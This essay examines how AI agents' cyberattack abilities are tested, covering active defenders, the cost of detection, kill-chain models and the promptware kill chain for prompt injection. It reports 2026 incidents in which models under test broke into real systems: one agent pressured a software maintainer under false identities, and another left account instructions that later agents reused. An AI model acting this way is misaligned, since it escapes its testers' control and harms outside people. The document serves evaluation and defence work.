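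An active defender would show how an agent responds when it loses something it relied on. In a test of a single stage, the tester gives the agent whatever it needs before it starts. Even in a simulation of a complete attack, a stolen password normally works until the end. A defender might cancel it after an hour, and the agent would have to go back to scouting for another way in. An agent that does well on every stage separately might handle this badly, for example by continuing to try the same password.

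Sperisen and colleagues at RAND conclude that tests need active defenders because simpler settings no longer challenge models, but they warn that human defenders are expensive and that results depend on the defenders' skill. If one person had watched each of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs on Zero Energy, and the runs averaged about the median of 42.6 hours, the work would have taken roughly 470 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks. That person would also have learned from the early runs, so the last run would have faced a better defender than the first.

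#### An experiment with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used AI agents as defenders instead. They ran an attacking agent on several simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending agent that could fix weaknesses, look for intruders and respond to them. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, as the defender. For the first two networks, it gives the results of the most effective defensive strategy.

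| Simulated network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small network of 6 machines | Attacker found every hidden string | None |
| Larger network of 30 machines | Attacker found every hidden string | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | Attacker took over all 16 machines | None |
| Company network | Attacker took over 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer, or about 6 |

On the company network, the attacker also progressed only a third as fast.

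These effects are large, but they don't show that the defender stopped attacks already in progress. On the two smaller test platforms, Opus 4.6 finished its first round of fixes in only 4 to 15 minutes, so it may have removed weaknesses before the attacker reached them. A network hardened in advance could block the same attacks without anyone responding. Comparing results with and without a defender can't separate the effect of early fixes from that of responding to an attack in progress.

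The defenders also had unusual freedom. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried one defender at a critical point in the network, one on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines. Few organisations would give an AI system that much control. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, a defender who cancels every password in a hospital may stop an intruder but would also lock out the nurses.

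A test has to measure more than detection. On the company network, scoring only the speed of detection would have wrongly ranked a smaller model above Opus 4.6. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender at all.

Even this experiment retained the stages in one respect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacking agent to follow the kill chain and ATT&CK, although they gave it no fixed script. An agent with these instructions might keep to the usual order more closely than one that received only a goal. (Several of the authors work for a security company, Alias Robotics, and others for the company that supplied the last two networks.)

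### The cost of detection

AISI's ranges didn't penalise alerts, so an agent had no reason to avoid triggering them. A run that triggered many alerts is therefore weak evidence that the agent couldn't have been stealthy, and a successful run is weak evidence that it would have succeeded on a monitored network.

Penalizing alarms could change which of two agents looks more dangerous. Suppose agent A reaches its goal in nine runs out of ten but sets off an alarm in eight, while agent B reaches its goal in six and sets off an alarm in one. Without a penalty, A looks more dangerous. If every alarm ended the run, A would succeed at most twice and B at least five times.

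Irregular scores evasion separately from its complete attack scenarios, so the scores can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have avoided detection in the scenarios it solved. It might be stealthy on easy scenarios and noisy on difficult ones, or the reverse.

*StealthBench* (2026) connects the two more closely by examining records of agents' work on offensive security tasks. Language models judge from each record whether the agent behaved recklessly. In every model family tested, agents solved more tasks than they could without behaving recklessly. This kind of scoring is easier to set up because it doesn't require a monitored network. But its developers have not yet checked whether real detection software would catch the same behaviour, or whether agents could learn to satisfy the judges while still leaving traces.

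Booz Allen bases the scores in its Cyber Weapon Index on network traffic, records from individual machines and an intrusion detection system, not on the model's own account of its actions. This avoids giving a model credit for invented successes like those GTG-1002's agents reported. But an intrusion detection system by itself only raises an alert. Somebody still has to decide how the alert should affect the attacker, and that depends on the victim, because the same alert might bring a response within minutes at a bank and go unread for a month at a small charity.

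### Changing networks and open routes

A conventional cyber range changes only when the attacker does something. On a real network, employees log in, change their passwords, take laptops home and install updates. An agent that studied the network in the morning may be relying on outdated information by the afternoon. A short test of a single stage would probably end before these changes mattered.

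*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests automated defenders under some of this variation. Before each run, the researchers randomly decided whether simulated employees would be active, which machines the attacker would prioritise and whether some machines would be missing. The defender with the highest average score succeeded largely because it lost fewer points for its defensive measures than its rivals did. It was more cautious about intervening, which matters when some network activity is legitimate.

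Changing a network between runs shows whether an agent's success depends on one particular network, while changing it during a run shows whether the agent notices that its information is out of date. The simulated employees provided some variation during runs, but the study evaluated the defenders and not the attacker.

Zero Energy, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the clearest published example of a range with no planted route. A fixed sequence of stages would have given the models at least indirect clues about what kind of route to expect. The disadvantage is that the range took a lot of work, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

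### Long runs and human help

A test of continuous operation needs to allow long attempts, as AISI's ranges already do. The 60-minute limit that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set on their smaller networks would have stopped even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy more than four hours before it succeeded. The test also needs to report results over the course of a run, as AISI's charts for The Last Ones do, because a single final score can't distinguish an agent that got stuck early from one that was still making progress.

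For a government institute, time is often a bigger problem than the cost of tokens. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's tests, the speaker says AISI chose automated tests early on partly because it often has only a short period with a model before release. Automated runs can happen in parallel, but a two-day run still takes up two days of that period.

AISI's estimates of progress over months and years show how quickly models have improved on self-contained tasks, but AISI says the curve it fits to past results is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. According to Help Net Security, AISI also said in May that this evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, so faster improvement on the same tasks wouldn't show that either.

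Counting human interventions seems to have less support among evaluators than the other requirements. Most tests of complete attacks allow none. This tests autonomy cleanly and fits the part of OpenAI's threshold that requires a model to work without human help. But such tests can't measure how much a little help would add, and operators in real campaigns such as GTG-1002's have provided some.

A raw count of interventions would also be misleading, because restarting a frozen program and supplying the idea that makes an attack work would each count as one. A short description of the kind of help, like the one Sperisen and colleagues gave, is more useful.

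Booz Allen tested 18 models without human help or the usual scaffolding software. It gave each an attacker's machine and measured how far it got into a defended network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the headline indicates, the ranking no longer held once cheap software was added. The test may still fairly measure what models can do alone, but attackers have no reason to use them that way.

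### What AI does for defenders

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone omit the help the same models give defenders. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have to weigh these benefits when they judge cyber risk. Suppose a new model raises attackers' success rate from 20% to 40% against organisations that defend themselves as before, but only to 22% against those that also use the new model. A test on an undefended network can't measure either the 40% or the 22%. Attackers' average success rate would also depend on how many organisations adopt the model and how soon.

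Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders won't become too easy, because attackers and defenders will improve together. This may keep the tests challenging, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. If both sides improved equally, the attacker's success rate could stay at 30% for years while the attacker became far more dangerous to anyone with older defences. Testers could keep results comparable by using the same defender every year, but stronger attackers would eventually beat it every time.

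The table shows the published tests that came closest to each requirement by December 2026.

| Requirement | Closest published test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | The defenders were AI agents with unusual freedom |
| A cost for detection | *StealthBench* | No check against real detection software |
| Changing surroundings | *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* | It evaluated defenders |
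| Long token budgets | AISI's ranges | Some real attackers use far more tokens |
| No fixed route | Zero Energy | All published runs used one network |
| Progress during a run | AISI's charts for The Last Ones | They count steps along a planted route |
| A count of human interventions | RAND's description of its own role | It describes the kind of help but is not a standard measure |
| Comparison with AI-assisted defence | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | It leaves out many of the constraints on real defenders |

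### Tests that reached real systems

According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a similar disclosure by a private testing company. Long, realistic tests increase this risk because they give an agent more time and more tools to do something its testers didn't intend.

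Tests of a single stage aren't necessarily safe either. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during one in July. OpenAI has since built an offline environment for training and testing its most advanced models and added several layers of isolation. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company then had its strongest models look for weaknesses in the new containment. They found some, so the exercise is worth repeating as models improve.

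Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests. The models' instructions described the exercises as simulations, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

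The AISI incident did involve deception. AISI's August *Incident Report* covers a test that compared an existing range with a new one. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

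Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The difference is large, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

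AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and the agents were persistent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear before that a model with alignment training needed this instruction. None of these reasons fully explains the behaviour, since some agents went beyond the limits even when they had all the information they needed to solve the task properly. It was also unclear how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

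The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, but its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and test designs that assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

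In November, the Australian government published similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them short-lived credentials, and practising an emergency shutdown. It also warns testers not to rely only on instructions or on a model's built-in safeguards. The incidents support that warning, but they don't show that clear and correct instructions would have failed, because Anthropic's models had received false information about their surroundings and AISI's agents had received no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone.

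### Realism, repeatability and safety

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, and also easier to repeat because agents can't leave anything online for later agents to find. But a model that fails offline might succeed with a connection. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. With its tighter controls, AISI is trying to allow some access without returning to the conditions of July.

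Active defenders could make containment harder. Each route they block makes the task more difficult, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions. A convincing simulation would also make it harder for an agent to notice that it had reached a real network by mistake. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents already discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

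One of AISI's safety measures conflicts with realism in a similar way. After the incident, AISI began adding checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route. Zero Energy has no planted route, so testers couldn't run quite the same check there. They could confirm that some solution exists, but an agent might still find one they would have wanted to prohibit.

A realistic test also needs more runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. If an active defender had reduced that to six, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many runs. At the model's median cost and duration, 48 runs would cost about $8,000 and take about 740 hours in total. Automated defenders could handle many runs at once, but a human team would have to work through them all or accept a much less precise result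 from fewer runs.

AISI has also tried a more realistic setting, a staging copy of its own research platform in a defended cloud environment. AISI owned the platform, so it had permission to run the test. Over two weeks, several leading models searched the copy for configuration mistakes and helped AISI find and fix several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But the exercise didn't test whether the models could carry out a complete attack while somebody tried to stop them, and other organisations' platforms may not resemble AISI's.

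#### Watching real attacks instead

Real attacks have much of what simulations lack, including employees who use the network, defenders who respond and operators who step in when an agent gets stuck. Studying these attacks doesn't expose anybody to new risks, and it can show whether a test measures an ability that attackers are using. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said in November that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. The original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy therefore seems to have played little part in those attacks.

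But evidence from real attacks arrives late. In September, Martin wrote that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. A developer that waited for such evidence would learn about the danger only after the attacks had begun, and would learn nothing about a model it hadn't released.

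Developers also see less of the misuse than they used to. The NCSC says that attackers' costs have fallen largely because attack software is easy to obtain and attackers can combine it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. When an attacker runs an open model on their own computer, the model's developer receives no record of the requests. A reseller's account may mix many customers' requests, which makes any one operation harder to reconstruct.

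Even good records of real attacks rarely include every failed attempt, because victims may never notice a failure and have little reason to report one they do notice. Twelve known intrusions could have come from twelve attempts or twelve thousand. In a test, the tester knows how many attempts there were.

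## For which purposes do stages still work?

Stages still work well as a vocabulary for reports. They also help defenders plan what to detect, as long as nobody mistakes a full chart for good protection. They are less useful during an attack, because an intruder may get through several stages before anyone reacts, and they are a poor basis for ranking attackers. The four uses depend on different assumptions about order, separability and coverage, so agents don't affect them equally:

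| Purpose | What it assumes | Do agents break the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing attacks in reports | Coverage | Only for orchestration |
| Planning what to detect | Separability | Partly, but it was already weak |
| Responding during an attack | Order, with enough time between stages | Often, mainly through speed |
| Ranking attackers | Coverage and separability | Yes |

### A shared vocabulary

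Report writers need a label for each of an intruder's actions, but the actions can occur in any order. Stages still work for this purpose almost as well as they did before agents. Every action that Anthropic's staff identified in a year of misuse matched an ATT&CK entry, and the FBI sorted attacks by agents under the usual tactics. Orchestration has no label, but a report can describe it in a sentence or two.

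A bigger problem is that people apply the labels inconsistently, and did so before agents arrived. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the rules that three commercial security products were using in October 2022 to recognise attacks. They found 37 threats, such as particular malicious programs or software flaws, that were named in at least two sets of rules. Some rules for the same behaviour carried different ATT&CK labels, each defensible. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the same attack depending on which product raised the alarm.

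Virkud and colleagues still consider ATT&CK useful for explaining alarms. A person reading an explanation can also read the details behind the label, so an odd label does limited harm.

Software has more trouble with the gaps. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) finds that machine-readable threat data derived from ATT&CK lack the order of actions, the conditions each action requires and assumptions about the victim's network. The data provide common terms for describing attacks, but without these details a program can't reliably replay an attack for a training exercise.

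### Planning what to detect

Many organisations plan their detection with a chart of ATT&CK techniques, coloured green for those they cover and red for those they don't. The chart treats each technique as separate and "covered" as meaning the same thing for all of them. In a 2020 survey cited by Virkud and colleagues, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

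The three products in the 2022 comparison had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage fell to about 25%. So roughly half of the covered techniques depended on alerts that busy analysts might set aside.

Of the 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any of the products. Rules for some of these would have caused too many false alarms, and other techniques take place where the products can't detect them. Together, the products covered only four of the ten Reconnaissance techniques and two of the seven Resource Development techniques. Autonomous agents don't change this, since software on a victim's computers can't detect an attacker's preparations somewhere else. The products and the catalogue have both changed since 2022, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't describe today's products.

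MITRE's own researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Feffer (2026) explains in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can colour the same technique green on their charts and have very different abilities to detect it. Feffer's method counts "implementations", which are distinct ways of carrying out a technique. If a technique has eight known implementations and an organisation's rules detect two of them, its coverage is 2/8, even though the box is green.

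The method also scores each rule on robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering the rule, and precision, which is how well the rule distinguishes malicious activity from ordinary work. An alarm for a particular file name can be precise, but an attacker can avoid it just by renaming the file. An alarm for every administrator login is much harder to avoid, but nearly all the people who trigger it will be administrators doing their jobs.

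MITRE then applied the method in two case studies. One examined 144 detection rules, and the other used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the Volt Typhoon study showed that high coverage of techniques can hide missing implementations and weak rules.

The difference between one green box and 2/8 matters more when an intruder can easily change methods. If an intruder picks one of the eight implementations at random, the defender has a 25% chance of noticing. An agent that tries three different implementations has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm, so persistence makes it easier to detect. But the alarm may come too late, and an agent that learns from a blocked attempt will eventually use one of the six implementations that the defender can't see, which a person who always works in the same way might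 never have found.

Feffer's method covers only the eight known implementations, which MITRE collected, with a language model's help, from ATT&CK and a public library of security tests. If an agent devised a ninth, the organisation's score would stay at 2/8. Feffer doesn't report whether organisations with higher scores catch more intruders.

MITRE is also moving away from treating each technique by itself, as its reorganisation of ATT&CK's detection guidance in October 2025 showed. One of MITRE CTID's research questions for 2026 is how combining several signals makes detection harder to evade.

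None of Feffer's three measures includes time, so a rule that raises an alarm after an hour can score as well as one that raises it immediately. In related work at MITRE, Cunningham (2026) rates log sources partly on how soon they report an activity. That speed may matter as much as robustness when the intruder is fast.

### Responding during an attack

Breaking a link in the kill chain still stops an agent that has no way around it. But defenders who want to intervene during the attack also need the intruder's actions to leave traces, and they need enough time to act on them:

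time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the attacker still needs

Suppose defenders need 30 minutes before they can act, and the attacker has four stages left. If each stage takes two hours, the defenders can act during the first and still have three more stages in which to stop the attack. If each takes five minutes, the attacker finishes ten minutes before the defenders can act. Both attacks go through the stages in order, so the kill chain describes them equally well, but it is useful to the defenders only in the slower one.

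#### How much time do defenders have?

Criminals had removed many of the pauses between stages before attacks by agents became common. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Google's Mandiant. CrowdStrike (2026) measured how long criminals took to move from their first foothold to another machine. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (SecurityBrief, 2026) describes an especially fast theft from the same research. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports an estimate for attacks by agents from CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers.

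| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Handover from one criminal group to another, 2022 | Median of more than 8 hours | Kutscher |
| The same handover, 2025 | Median of 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| First foothold to another machine, 2025 | Average of 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to the start of data theft, in one intrusion | Less than 4 minutes | SecurityBrief |
| A full intrusion by agents, 2026 | Minutes | Nicole |
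| Time an intruder goes undetected, 2025 | Median of 14 days | Kutscher |

The most striking change is the fall in the time between break-in and handover, from eight hours to 22 seconds, and it didn't require AI agents. One group breaks in and passes the access to another, often a ransomware gang. The first group now commonly installs the second group's preferred software during the break-in, so the second can start work immediately and defenders no longer have a pause in which to act. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

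An intruder who goes unnoticed for 14 days has about 700 times as long as the 29 minutes the average criminal needs to reach a second machine. The comparison is rough, because the two companies investigate different victims. But if an organisation takes two weeks to notice an intruder, it makes little difference whether the intruder needs 29 minutes or three. Faster attacks most reduce the value of good security teams, which might previously have responded within the hour.

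Some attackers are not trying to be fast. In espionage cases, the median time before detection was 122 days, the same as in cases of North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs. Defenders have plenty of time to respond to such intruders stage by stage, but the traces may disappear first. Kutscher describes one espionage backdoor that went undetected for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90. An analyst who found the backdoor could infer from the kill chain that the intruder had broken in earlier, but the evidence of how would be gone.

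It is hard to say how typical Meyers's "minutes" are, because the estimate includes no average or definition of a full intrusion, though CrowdStrike had tracked 26 cases in 30 days. The FBI's fastest cases took up to three hours to reach privileged access. That is short for a team that works only office hours, but it could be long enough for a team that watches the network at night.

#### A warning the day before

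Automatic defences can act without a human decision. Symantec, a security company, describes an attack from September 2026 in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*. The attackers broke into one of the retailer's web servers. At first they typed their commands by hand and made mistakes, and security software stopped every malicious program they tried to use. The next day, they switched to long, error-free commands that an AI model had apparently written. Within minutes, they began collecting passwords and moving to other machines.

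On the first day, breaking a link worked as the kill chain model predicts, and no person had to react, but it stopped only those attempts. The blocked programs were also a warning, a day before the attackers started moving through the retailer's network. If the retailer had waited for that movement, it would have had minutes to respond.

Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alarms as signs that a more serious intrusion may follow. Stages therefore still have a role in responding to fast attackers, though much of the work shifts to before the attack. Defenders can decide in advance which steps an attacker probably can't avoid, block those automatically, and reserve staff time for early warnings. They still have to choose blocks that won't lock out too many legitimate users.

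### Ranking attackers

Someone who ranks attackers by their techniques or completed stages assumes that danger is roughly the sum of these parts. This assumption fails most clearly for agents, because an attacker can become more dangerous by combining the same parts better. GTG-1002, for example, received Anthropic's highest risk score but used a fairly ordinary number of techniques.

The attack on the retailer shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. On the first day, an analyst could reasonably have placed the attackers near the bottom, since they made typing errors and nothing they tried got past the security software. A day later they were moving through the network. Assuming the same people were at work, they had changed their tools overnight but were hardly more skilled. Geller reports CrowdStrike's prediction that low-skilled hackers will become much more dangerous within a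 year. If CrowdStrike is right, such jumps will become more common.

Counting completed stages can also underrate attackers who buy access. In 30% of the ransomware operations that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers started from an earlier compromise, twice the share of the year before. A gang that buys access may never carry out the first stages itself, so it would score lower than a gang that does everything, even though it could do the same damage to a hospital.

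Ranking attackers by speed alone would be no better, because it would put a criminal group that strikes within minutes above spies who remain in a government network for four months. Defenders can still use stages to describe what each attacker did, but they need other information, such as the victims and the harm done, to decide which attacker to worry about first.

### New kill chains for attacks on AI

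Two prominent kill chains that researchers have proposed in response to AI agents describe attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them. In an attack on an AI system, the system is the target or a way in, as when an office assistant reads a malicious e-mail. In an attack by an AI system, an agent does the attacker's work, and the victim may not use AI at all. GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda carried out attacks of this second kind. One operation can involve both if an attacker takes over a company's agent and uses it against the rest of the network.

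#### The Agentic Kill Chain

Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, in *The Agentic Kill Chain*, start from the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy. A person or machine in the loop takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do, does it, and then looks again at what has changed. The four phases of their kill chain describe how an attacker could corrupt this process in someone else's agent:

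1. Semantic Infection: harmful text gets into what the agent reads (observe).
2. Cognitive Compromise: the text changes the agent's beliefs, goals or plans (orient and decide).
3. Agency Propagation: the agent uses its legitimate access to influence other agents that trust it (act).
4. Systemic Execution: the agents cause harm that is difficult to undo, such as a fraudulent payment (impact).

The model highlights attacks in which every login is valid and the agent has permission for every action. Conventional security software may not flag them. Piccardo and colleagues therefore propose checking what the agent reads and whether its requests fit its purpose, and adding circuit breakers that can halt harmful actions.

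The model was tested on a single scenario of financial fraud involving several agents. This shows how the phases could apply, but it can't show how many real attacks the proposed checks would catch or how often they would interrupt legitimate work. Lockheed Martin's 2009 case study also covered only one attacker, though a real one.

The Agentic Kill Chain originated in a loop, but its four phases run in a line, so it handles an attacker who returns to an earlier phase no better than the original kill chain does. Applying the loop itself to an attacking agent would not help much either. An agent observes and acts throughout an intrusion, so a defender who knew it was in the "decide" phase would still know almost nothing about how far it had got.

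#### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use "promptware" for text, images or other input that makes an AI application misuse its permissions. They divide an attack into five steps with names familiar from ATT&CK:

| Step | What it means for an AI application |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | Malicious instructions reach the model through prompt injection |
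| Privilege Escalation | The model does something it was trained to refuse |
| Persistence | The instructions remain in its memory or stored documents |
| Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other users, devices or services |
| Actions on Objective | The attacker steals data, commits fraud or causes other harm |

Their main contribution is to separate prompt injection from what comes after it. They argue that nobody can block prompt injection as a class, because a language model reads trusted instructions and untrusted material as one stream of text. If they are right, defenders can't count on stopping the first stage and have more reason to concentrate on the later ones. For example, malicious instructions can't persist in an assistant that keeps no memory or documents between sessions, even if the injection worked.

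Attacks don't always follow the stages in strict order. If the malicious instructions ask for something the model would do anyway, the attacker can skip overcoming its training and go straight from the first step to the harm. When an attack spreads to another user's assistant, the last steps against one victim also begin the attack on the next.

Nassi and colleagues support their model by mapping past attacks onto it. The mapping is reasonable evidence that the labels fit, and so that the model can serve as the common vocabulary they want. It is weak evidence that defenders could use the model to predict an attack, because the researchers already knew how each past attack ended. The latest version of ATT&CK overlaps with the model's first step, since it now lists direct and indirect prompt injection.

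#### Attacks by agents

Neither kill chain describes how an attacking agent chooses and combines its actions, which is the gap that GTG-1002 exposed. Attack Flow can record when an agent returns to earlier steps, but it is mainly a tool for analysing an incident and won't give defenders more time to respond during one. The cross-cutting categories that Anthropic's staff want MITRE to add would cover orchestration directly, but until they exist, nobody can test whether analysts would apply them consistently.

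*LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), covers attacks on agents separately from the use of agents for attack and defence. It describes agents' attack capabilities as adaptive, yet it arranges what agents can do by the stages of a cyber operation. The two are compatible because Xu and colleagues needed headings for a large body of research, and a heading such as "reconnaissance" is just as useful to a reader whether the agent scouts once or a hundred times.
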